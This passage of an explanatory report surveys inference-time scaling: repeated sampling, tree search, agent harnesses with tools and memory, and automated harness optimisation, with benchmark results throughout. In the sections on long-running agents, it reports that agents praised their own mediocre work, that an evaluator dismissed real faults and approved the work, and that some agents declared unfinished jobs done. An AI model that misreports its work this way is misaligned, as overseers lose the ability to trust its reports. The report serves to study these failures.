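where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task, both negative when coverage rises with k. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. It also predicts that reaching 70% would take about 2,600 attempts, ten times as many as reaching 56%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that such results look like steady progress only because the charts use a logarithmic scale for the number of attempts. Between roughly 20% and 80%, each further percentage point multiplies the cost by about the same factor. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains the plateau by the mix of problems: once the easy ones are done, each new one often takes exponentially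 more attempts. Many samples can let a cheap model match an expensive one, but mainly on problems the cheap model already solves sometimes, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026).

The 56% measures coverage, because the benchmark's own tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them. A programmer fixing a new bug would seldom have those tests. On MATH, where no program could check the reasoning, Brown and colleagues compared coverage with the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer. These were a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of the three methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. On many problems, a correct answer turned up in 1% of attempts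 or fewer, too rarely to win any vote.

Some of the coverage could be luck, since many of these problems have short numerical answers and 10,000 guesses will match some of them by chance. To check, the researchers read 105 reasoning chains in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, so a better judge could have used it to recognize the correct answer. They did not check Pythia-160M in the same way, and this tiny model's 57% coverage on MATH is much harder to attribute to sound reasoning.

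### Searching over partial solutions

Voting and best-of-n choose only among finished answers, so a model that makes a mistake at the start still writes the rest of its answer. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Tree of Thoughts* using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first operation.

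Tree of Thoughts has the model judge its progress after each step. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 first proposes several operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Given a second prompt, it then rates whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the five best candidates, and repeats the process until one number is left. From 4, 4 and 10, the remaining steps could be 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

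| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Vote of 100 chains | 9 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per step | 45 |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per step | 74 |

The tree search did better than a perfect judge choosing among 100 separate chains would have. It used fewer output tokens per game than the 100 chains (5,500 against 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47). On GSM8K, where most chains already succeed, a simple version of tree search raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%.

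In the Game of 24, proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the search solved 19% of games. Using GPT-4 only for judging raised this to 31%, while using it only for proposing raised it to 64%. On small crosswords, however, poor judging limited the results. The search reached the full solution to 7 of 20 puzzles but chose it as the answer for only 4. It also abandoned some promising grids as impossible because GPT-4 did not recognise rare or obsolete words.

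Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, added feedback from outside the model. Their program, LATS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. It repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, has the model propose several continuations, runs them, and scores the results. If an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into later prompts. To decide which partial solution s to extend, the program compares

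V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)).

V(s) is the average value found below s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(p) is the number of visits to the solution s was built from, and w is a constant. The second term is large for options the search has rarely visited, which keeps the program from settling too early on one approach.

On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote its own tests, used them to guide the search, and submitted one program for grading. This raised its score from 80.1% to 92.7%. Reflexion, a simpler method that revises a single solution using test results and written reflections, achieved most of that gain, reaching 91.0%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the search had a larger advantage over Reflexion, scoring 83.8% against 68.1%.

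Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 42% for the best of 250 independent attempts. However, the program received feedback on whether each answer was right, which a user who doesn't know the answer could not provide. LATS also has to return to earlier states to try other branches, which is easy with text but not possible after an agent has sent an email.

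### When wrong answers pass the check

Unit tests are a stronger check than a model's opinion, but a faulty program can still pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this puts a ceiling on what repetition can achieve. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability f. If correct programs always pass, sampling until something passes gives a correct program with probability

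p / (p + f).

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If p and f are both 5%, the result is right half the time, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million. A stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time in one attempt will therefore be more accurate, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

To measure f, Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming problems, and ran them on many more tests. One function was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited sampling, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Brown and colleagues had found that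 weaker models could overtake GPT-4o through repeated sampling, but any false pass on their coding tests would have counted as a success.

False passes also make long searches risky. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1 and each false pass as −4. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they compared this way, even when computation was treated as free. Easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty. The right penalty depends on how the programs will be used, and with a low penalty the best number of attempts was much higher for some models.

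This explains why formal proofs gain most from sampling. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so f is zero and the formula gives 1 for any p above zero. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the model only has to try again. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Code gains the next most, since tests catch many errors with little effort, but tests can also accept wrong code or reject correct code. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of issues had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. Essays and business plans have no comparable check, so someone has to trust a judge.

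### Sampling from recent models

Much stronger models are still better at finding a good answer than at recognising one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and sampled five attempts per task. In one experiment the model chose among its own attempts, and in the other the researchers used the benchmark's tests to choose.

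| Model | One attempt → model chooses from five (%) | One attempt → tests choose from five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 → 74.7 | 69.9 → 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 → 79.2 | 75.9 → 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.4 → 62.9 | 56.9 → 74.1 |
| Average | 68.2 → 72.3 | 67.6 → 82.0 |

Self-selection raised scores by 4 points on average, less than a third of the 14-point gain from using the tests to choose. It still helped all three models and required no outside information.

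How much a model gains by choosing among its own answers varies with the task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an open model that runs several agents in parallel and picks one result itself. This added 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench. On part of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it closed about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and the best of three. A plausible reason is that a model can check a proposed fact against the clues in the question more easily than it can tell whether a change to a large program is correct.

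Sampling many answers can fail to improve accuracy when the selection rule is only a form of voting. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models that must find the right location to click on a screen. With eight samples, coverage (how often at least one sample is correct) was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than greedy accuracy. Choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points, because the correct location was often outside the main cluster.

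Trained judges can also compare options for a single step, which avoids repeating a whole session. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) presents a small verifier that ranks alternative next actions for a coding agent. It raised MiniMax-M2.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.47% to 77.20% and increased cost by 9%, not counting the verifier's training. The program used the verifier at only 3.43% of steps, and checking every step added substantial cost without consistent gains.

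## Tools, memory and agent loops

Step-by-step prompts and voting can draw only on the question and what the model learned in training, so they can't show what a file on someone's computer contains or whether a new program runs. A harness can open the file, run the program and add the results to the prompt.

### One bug fix, step by step

SWE-agent is an early harness for repairing software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, show part of a repair to a Python mathematics library. A file of 3,093 lines sorted equations into types, and one branch failed to check that all the powers in an equation were the same. A repair like this goes as follows:

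1. The harness builds the first prompt from general instructions, documentation for the available commands, a worked demonstration and the bug report.
2. The model writes a short thought and one command, such as a search for a function that the report mentions.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. If the reply contains no valid command, the harness adds an error message and calls the model again.
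4. The model reads the longer prompt and writes its next thought and command. In the mathematics library, it replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version that checks the powers, and the harness displayed the changed file.
5. The run ends when the model submits its work. It also ends when the run has cost $4, in which case the harness submits whatever edits exist.

In most runs, the model began by searching for the faulty code or writing a small script to reproduce the bug. From the fifth step on, it mostly alternated between editing code and running Python.

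In symbols, the model reads a context cₜ and writes an action aₜ, and the harness returns an observation oₜ₊₁. The next context is

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

Anything the model finds out during the run has to be in the context or somewhere the harness can fetch it from.

Current products still work this way. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents share one core loop, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex (a coding agent that shares its name with the company's 2021 model). They differ more in what surrounds the loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts seven subsystems and finds that each ranges from very simple to very elaborate. For memory, Mini-SWE-Agent just keeps the whole history, while Codex maintains notes from one session to the next. *Don't Blame the Large Language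 Model* (2026) compared five harnesses and found that they vary most in security, meaning which commands an agent may run and how far the harness isolates those commands from the rest of the computer.

### Running code instead of predicting its result

A code interpreter runs code, which lets a model calculate exactly. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced the written reasoning in a few-shot prompt with short programs. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these numbers under names such as "money_initial" and "bagel_cost", multiplies to find what she spent, and subtracts that from $23. For each new problem, the model writes a similar program and Python runs it, so the model doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

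The table shows results for the Codex model. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with one number in each question replaced by a random number of up to seven digits. An example of an Object Counting question is how many vegetables are in a list of household items.

| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Hard (%) | Object Counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 | 37.6 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 | 73.0 |
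| Program, which Python runs | 72.0 | 61.2 | 96.7 |
| Program and its predicted result | 23.2 | not tested | not tested |

The last row tests whether the gain came from writing code or from running it. The model wrote the same kind of program but had to predict the result itself. Its score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, far below ordinary chain of thought, so writing code helped this model only when the code was also run.

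The larger numbers in GSM-Hard hurt chain of thought mainly because the model could not calculate with them. In 16 of the 25 problems that Gao and colleagues examined, it wrote almost the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones. The interpreter added only 6.4 points on GSM8K, which needs little hard arithmetic because about half of its numbers lie between 0 and 8. Voting over 40 samples per problem reduced the difference to 2.4 points, with programs at 80.4% and chains of thought at 78.0%, probably because voting also removes many arithmetic errors.

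An interpreter cannot correct a program that describes the wrong calculation. In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 132 and gets 6 back from a shop, which leaves 74. A chain of thought subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and reached 62. Python would have returned 62 for the same calculation. PAL therefore needs a model that is already fairly good at writing programs. An older GPT-3 model that was weak at code did better with chain of thought than with PAL.

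### Looking things up while reasoning

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the PaLM model alternate between written thoughts and actions. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a page and retrieve its first five sentences, look for a phrase on that page, or give its final answer. The table compares this method with simpler prompts on HotPotQA, whose questions draw on several pages, and on FEVER, which tests whether a model can judge if Wikipedia supports a claim.

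| Method with PaLM | HotPotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote of 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Searches without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and searches (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 |

Searching helped on FEVER but slightly lowered the score on HotPotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 200 runs. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. Combining the methods worked best. On HotPotQA, the program switched to voting if ReAct had no answer after seven steps. On FEVER, it started with voting and switched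 to ReAct if no answer got at least half of the votes.

ReAct had a larger effect in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71% of the games when it wrote thoughts and 45% when it wrote only actions. The average over the six ReAct prompts was 57%. Both versions could take the same actions, so the gain came from prompting, not from tools. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts were responsible. It attributes the model's performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and finds that changes as small as using synonyms could disrupt it. The action-only prompts in the original experiment used the same example games, so similarity alone does not explain the 26-point difference. Still, the criticism makes it doubtful that the gain would carry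 over to unfamiliar tasks.

A tool differs in kind from a better prompt because it gives the model something that reasoning alone may not provide. In principle, a model could multiply two seven-digit numbers by writing out every step, but it might slip at any of them, and an interpreter removes that risk with very little computation. Search is a clearer example, because if a fact is in neither the weights nor the prompt, the model can produce it only by guessing, however long it reasons or however many samples it draws. A search tool can therefore do more than elicit abilities the model already has. It can let a fixed model succeed at tasks that it would fail in any reasonable number of attempts on its own.

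### An interface designed for a model

The ordinary Linux command line lets an agent search, edit and run anything in a code repository. Yang and colleagues asked whether a model would do better with commands designed for it. They used GPT-4 Turbo throughout and tested the parts of the interface on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite.

The model solved 11.0% of the issues with only the command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The average cost of a solved issue rose only from $1.46 to $1.67. The difference in the paper's summary is larger, at 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration in its prompt to a command-line agent without one. When neither agent had a demonstration, SWE-agent solved 16.3% and the command-line agent solved 7.3%, a difference of 9 points.

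| Version of SWE-agent | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 |
| No special editing command | 10.3 |
| Editing command without a syntax check | 15.0 |
| No special search command | 15.7 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| All earlier outputs kept in full, not just the last five | 15.0 |

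A difference of three percentage points is only nine issues, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. The largest loss came from removing the editing command. Without it, changing several lines means rewriting the whole file or using awkward shell commands that give no feedback. SWE-agent's command replaces a range of lines, rejects the edit if it breaks the syntax, and shows the result.

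The model did worse with a badly designed search tool than with none. When the tool showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do, the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context. The final version lists up to 50 results at once and, if there are more, prompts the model to narrow its search.

SWE-agent's gain came from presenting information and actions in a better form, because everything it could find or calculate was also available from the command line. That makes its gain more like one from prompting than PAL's was. It was also cheap to discover. The team read records of the agent's work on a few development problems and tried combinations of settings. They capped spending at $4 per issue, so testing one row of the table cost at most about $1,200.

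Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the issues with the same interface, but Yang and colleagues did not test it with the command line alone, so the interface's effect on its performance is unknown. The effects of the model and the interface are even harder to separate with newer agents. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026) says the company trains its Codex models specifically for the Codex harness.

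### Memory, compaction and subagents

Every step of the loop adds text to the prompt, and a model can read only a limited amount at once, called its context window. Even before the window is full, models recall details less accurately as the text gets longer. Anthropic, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, calls this "context rot" and advises developers to give the model the smallest set of useful tokens. For example, an agent can keep only file names in its context and open a file only when it needs the contents.

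Compaction shortens the history so the run can continue. SWE-agent used a fixed rule that reduced all but the last five outputs to one line each. Claude Code has the model write a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs but drops old tool outputs, then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. Of the coding agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, only Cline let the model decide when to compact, and only Gemini CLI checked the result.

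A summary may leave out a detail that matters later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, which is to store a complete log of the session outside the context window. The harness can then retrieve earlier events, and if it crashes, a new copy can resume from the last event in the log.

An agent can also keep notes in files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, explains why compaction was not enough for building a whole web application. In some sessions, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent sometimes saw that much of the work existed and declared the job done.

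Anthropic gave the first session a different prompt from the rest. The first session wrote a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and started a progress file. Each later session did a limited amount of work and left a record for the next. Because a new session has no memory of earlier ones, it used the feature list to see what was unfinished, and the progress file and version history to see what had been done.

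Notes are useful only if they stay short and current. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product with Codex and wrote none of its roughly one million lines of code by hand. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, but the file crowded the task out of the model's context and soon became outdated. The team then cut the file to about 100 lines that pointed to other documents, which included plans with logs of progress and decisions. Single runs often lasted more than six hours. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but there was no second team to compare with.

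Subagents are additional calls to a model, each with its own context. The main agent might ask one to find every place where a program handles passwords. The subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens, but Anthropic says subagents often return summaries of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the main agent's context short, although all the tokens the subagent reads still add to the cost.

The parts of an agent system can also interfere with each other. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested a coding agent with added memory. The agent's harness had a safeguard that stopped a run if the context kept filling up again soon after compaction. The memory system added text to every cycle, which made the safeguard easier to trigger. The researchers had to lower the amount the agent could read at once from 8,000 tokens to 6,000, and the safeguard still stopped the final phase once.

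### Checking work before submission

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) divides the controls on an agent into guides, which steer it before it acts, and sensors, which check its work afterwards. The cheapest sensors are ordinary programs such as tests and syntax checkers, which run in seconds and give reliable results. A second model can judge things that tests don't cover, but it costs more and its verdicts vary.

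OpenAI's team used both kinds. Its custom checkers returned error messages with instructions for fixing the problem, and other agents reviewed the code. Codex could also start the product, operate it in a browser and read its logs. Given a single prompt, it could reproduce a bug, fix it, confirm the fix in the running product and respond to reviewers. Lopopolo cautions that this depended heavily on how the team had set up that repository.

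Models are poor judges of their own work. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reports that its agents confidently praised their own work when people could see it was mediocre. The company's engineer divided the job among three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the program, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and listed faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it finished, and one stage had 27 of them.

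Early versions of the separate evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read the logs, found where the evaluator's judgement differed from his, and changed its prompt. He repeated this several times before the grading seemed reasonable.

He then asked both a single agent and the full harness, each using Claude Opus 4.5, for a program to make simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game with some faults. According to yx-yan's summary of the experiment, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. This was one comparison, judged by the person who designed the harness. It does not show what the single agent could have done with the same budget. A later, simpler version of the harness,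 using a newer model, spent about four hours and $124 building a music program. Its evaluator still caught serious gaps, including a record button that captured no sound.

### Where loops break

Each action in a loop starts from the results of earlier ones, so errors can build up. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never corrected, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one mistake. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better, but recovery gets harder as failures accumulate. In SWE-agent, a new attempt at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2%. Series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved issues. In about half of the unsolved issues, the agent simply submitted a fix that was wrong or too narrow.

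Mistakes can also spread through the files an agent leaves for later runs. Codex copied patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and OpenAI's engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up the results. They later wrote down their rules and had other Codex runs search for violations and propose fixes.

An early mistake in a detailed plan can spread to the later steps that follow the plan. Anthropic therefore told its planner to describe the product and leave most technical details to the generator. In related experiments on web design, the generator had to decide after each review whether to refine its design or start again with a different one. In the tenth round of designing a museum website, it replaced a conventional page with a three-dimensional gallery.

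Agents also spend a lot on failed attempts. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while its unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. It submitted a solution before its budget ran out for 93% of the issues it solved, compared with 69% of all issues. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a bigger budget would have helped much. Agents can stop too early as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish hastily as it neared the perceived end of its context window, even with compaction. Anthropic had to start new sessions with an empty context and written handover notes, but stopped doing so when a newer model no longer needed it.

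## Letting AI search for better prompts and harnesses

SWE-agent's developers improved their harness by reading records of failed runs, working out what had gone wrong, changing the interface and trying again. Current language models can do each of these steps, so researchers have begun to automate the process. A fixed model attempts the tasks, and a second model, or another copy of the first, rewrites the prompts and code around it.

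### From prompts to whole programs

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems partly by how much of the harness they are allowed to change. Prompt optimisers change the least. With DSPy, a programmer writes a program that calls a language model at several points. DSPy then searches for better instructions and examples for each call and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. GEPA has a model read records of runs with the current prompt, describe what went wrong and write a revised prompt. It repeats this over many generations, basing new prompts on the more successful earlier ones.

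Later systems rewrite the program as well. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a model writes new agents as code, building on the agents it has already found. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent modifies its own code, so a change that makes it better at coding may also make it better at the next modification. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes on coding tasks instead.

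### The Meta-Harness loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, argue that earlier optimisers gave the model too little information. They estimate that GEPA works from about 8,000 tokens of feedback per step, while a single test of a harness can produce 10 million tokens of records. Meta-Harness saves all of these records as files and lets a coding agent decide which to read:

1. The researchers supply a few starting harnesses. The system runs the fixed model under each of them on a set of search tasks, then saves the code, the scores and the traces (full records of prompts, replies and tool calls).
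2. The coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the files with ordinary search commands. In the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.
3. The agent works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes one or more new ones. These can be small edits or complete rewrites.
4. The system checks that each new harness runs, then tests it on the search tasks.
5. It saves the new code, scores and traces, and returns to step 2.
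6. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers take the harnesses that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost. They run these on test tasks that the agent has never seen.

A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In one run, the agent's first two harnesses each combined a code change with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent named the prompt as the likely cause, since both harnesses shared it, and tested the code changes separately. It eventually switched to a safer change that only added to the existing harness, which produced the best harness of the run.

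| Task | Best hand-designed harness in the comparison (%) | Meta-Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

In the classification tasks, the model receives labelled examples one at a time and the harness selects what to store. Most of the 7.7-point gain came from one dataset, on criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. On the 89-task benchmark, the leading score for Opus 4.6 was 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published code. Their harness beat the next-best entry, which scored 75.3%, by the equivalent of one task. They used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score because they thought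 the benchmark too small to divide.

In a fourth experiment, models could consult a library of solved problems while they worked on olympiad mathematics. The search produced a method for choosing which solutions to show. This method raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, although ordinary keyword search already reached 37.5%. The search had used only one of those models, but the method also worked with others.

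Access to the traces made a large difference in text classification. When the coding agent could see only earlier code and scores, its median harness reached 34.6% on the search tasks. The median was 34.9% when the agent also saw written summaries of the traces, and 50.0% when it saw the traces themselves. With the same number of tests, the best harness from GEPA reached 40.2%, compared with 44.2% from writing harnesses independently and keeping the best one, and 56.7% from Meta-Harness.

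In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) saved a batch of traces as text files and asked GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, to find repeated failures and edit the model's instructions. On two of four benchmarks, this single edit beat four full passes of a more elaborate optimiser called SkillOpt. On a spreadsheet benchmark it made the model worse, so their final method tests each edit on separate tasks before accepting it.

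### A model that edits its own harness

Meta-Harness uses a strong model to improve harnesses for other, often weaker, models. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model improve its own harness. After each round of tasks, the system groups failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system then tests each edit on two sets of tasks, and the model sees traces from only the first. The system accepts an edit only if the model solves more tasks in at least one set and no fewer in the other.

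The accepted edits were simple. One told MiniMax M2.5 to create a first version of the required output file early and improve it later. Another interrupted the model after 50 tool calls and told it to stop repeating a failed approach. A third told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never to rerun a failed command without changing something.

Scores rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, which covered command-line tasks, software repair and the use of everyday apps. GLM-5 had both the smallest gain, from 52.0% to 55.5% on software repair, and the largest, from 44.4% to 85.0% on apps. Gains were more likely because the models started with a bare harness that contained little more than file and command tools. They were also more likely because scores on the second set of tasks, which Zhang and colleagues call "held-out", helped decide which edits to keep, so an edit that did well there by luck could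 stay in.

### Search against simple resampling

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang et al., July 2026) identifies two flaws in earlier evaluations. First, researchers had not compared harness search with a baseline given the same number of attempts. A search that tries five harnesses on every task attempts each task five times, so it should be compared with five attempts under the original harness. Second, researchers often tuned a harness on the same tasks they used to report its score, so the score could improve because the harness fit those tasks.

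To correct the first flaw, Wang and colleagues gave every method five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. All methods started from the same harness, which had a single command-line tool. They used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering, for harness evolution, but switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere. The first two rows of the table are the averages from the sampling experiments described earlier, and the other rows cover the same three models.

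| Method | Without unit tests (%) | With unit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling: one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling: choose from five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement: each attempt revises the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution: revise one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling: revise the harness for each task separately | 71.8 | 75.5 |

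Without unit tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt under the original harness. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%, which suggests that a model's own judgement of its runs is a poor guide to rewriting its harness.

With unit tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution by more than 12 points, partly because the two were scored differently. The tests picked parallel sampling's final answer from several attempts, while the evolved harness had to succeed in a single attempt. If a task counts as solved when any of harness evolution's five runs solved it, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, compared with 82.0% for parallel sampling. Most of parallel sampling's lead therefore came from having several attempts.

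A comparison at a matched budget can still understate the value of a good harness. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task, whereas a harness can be reused without further search. This is an advantage only if the harness helps with new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested that by dividing the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final 34 was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

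This is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one, because each of the 34 tasks is worth about 3 points. The experiment also tested only one search system, with five rounds instead of Meta-Harness's usual 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little room for improvement, since a command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

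### Long games

ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to discover much more, because its turn-based games come without instructions and the agent has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Scores range from 0 to 100, with credit for completed levels and deductions for using more actions than people needed. Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on the 25 public games, allowing 2,000 actions in each. With harness scaling, the agent could write notes, instructions and new tools for itself during the game.

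| Model | Fixed harness | Agent may change its notes | Agent may change the whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The full version improved on the fixed harness by about 80% for both models. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens and marking routes. In one game, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. On EdgeBench, a set of longer strategy and simulation games where agents had 12 hours, the improvement averaged 11%.

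Games give more feedback than most work does. The agent sees the result of every action and can tell whether it has completed a level, so it can quickly drop a bad idea. The 80% gain also comes from adapting to each game while playing it, which the agent has to do again for the next game. It may be possible to adapt with less computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to adjust an optimised harness to each new task in one call. This beat using a single harness for all tasks on seven benchmarks, but it required reinforcement learning, so the gain does not come from fixed models alone.

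*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied whether lessons from some ARC-AGI-3 games help with others. The study used nine combinations of model and effort setting, with three independent runs of each. In every run, the model built a harness, saw how it performed on five practice games and revised it twice. All three versions were then tested on those five games and on twenty others that had no influence on the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations (27 runs × 3 versions × 25 games).

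From the first version to the last, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the others (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35), so 5.62 points of the improvement did not carry over. On the twenty new games, 15 of the final harnesses did better than the originals and 12 did worse. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness handled memory and limited actions, and its score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, it cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but its score fell by half, from 43.95 to 21.99.

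The models were free to keep an existing harness but never did. Even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. If the researchers had kept whichever version scored best on the practice games, the average gain on the new games would have been 4.53 points, and only five runs would have got worse. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

People have developed better harnesses for some of the same models. With Claude Opus 5, a harness developed under human direction scored 100 on every public game, while the model's own final harnesses averaged about 40 on the twenty new ones. The comparison favours the people, because they used all the public games when choosing their design. The gap was smaller with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, whose own harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6. However, it scores 99.9 with a simple harness that preserves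 its earlier reasoning, so it had little to gain from a search.

### What the gains consist of

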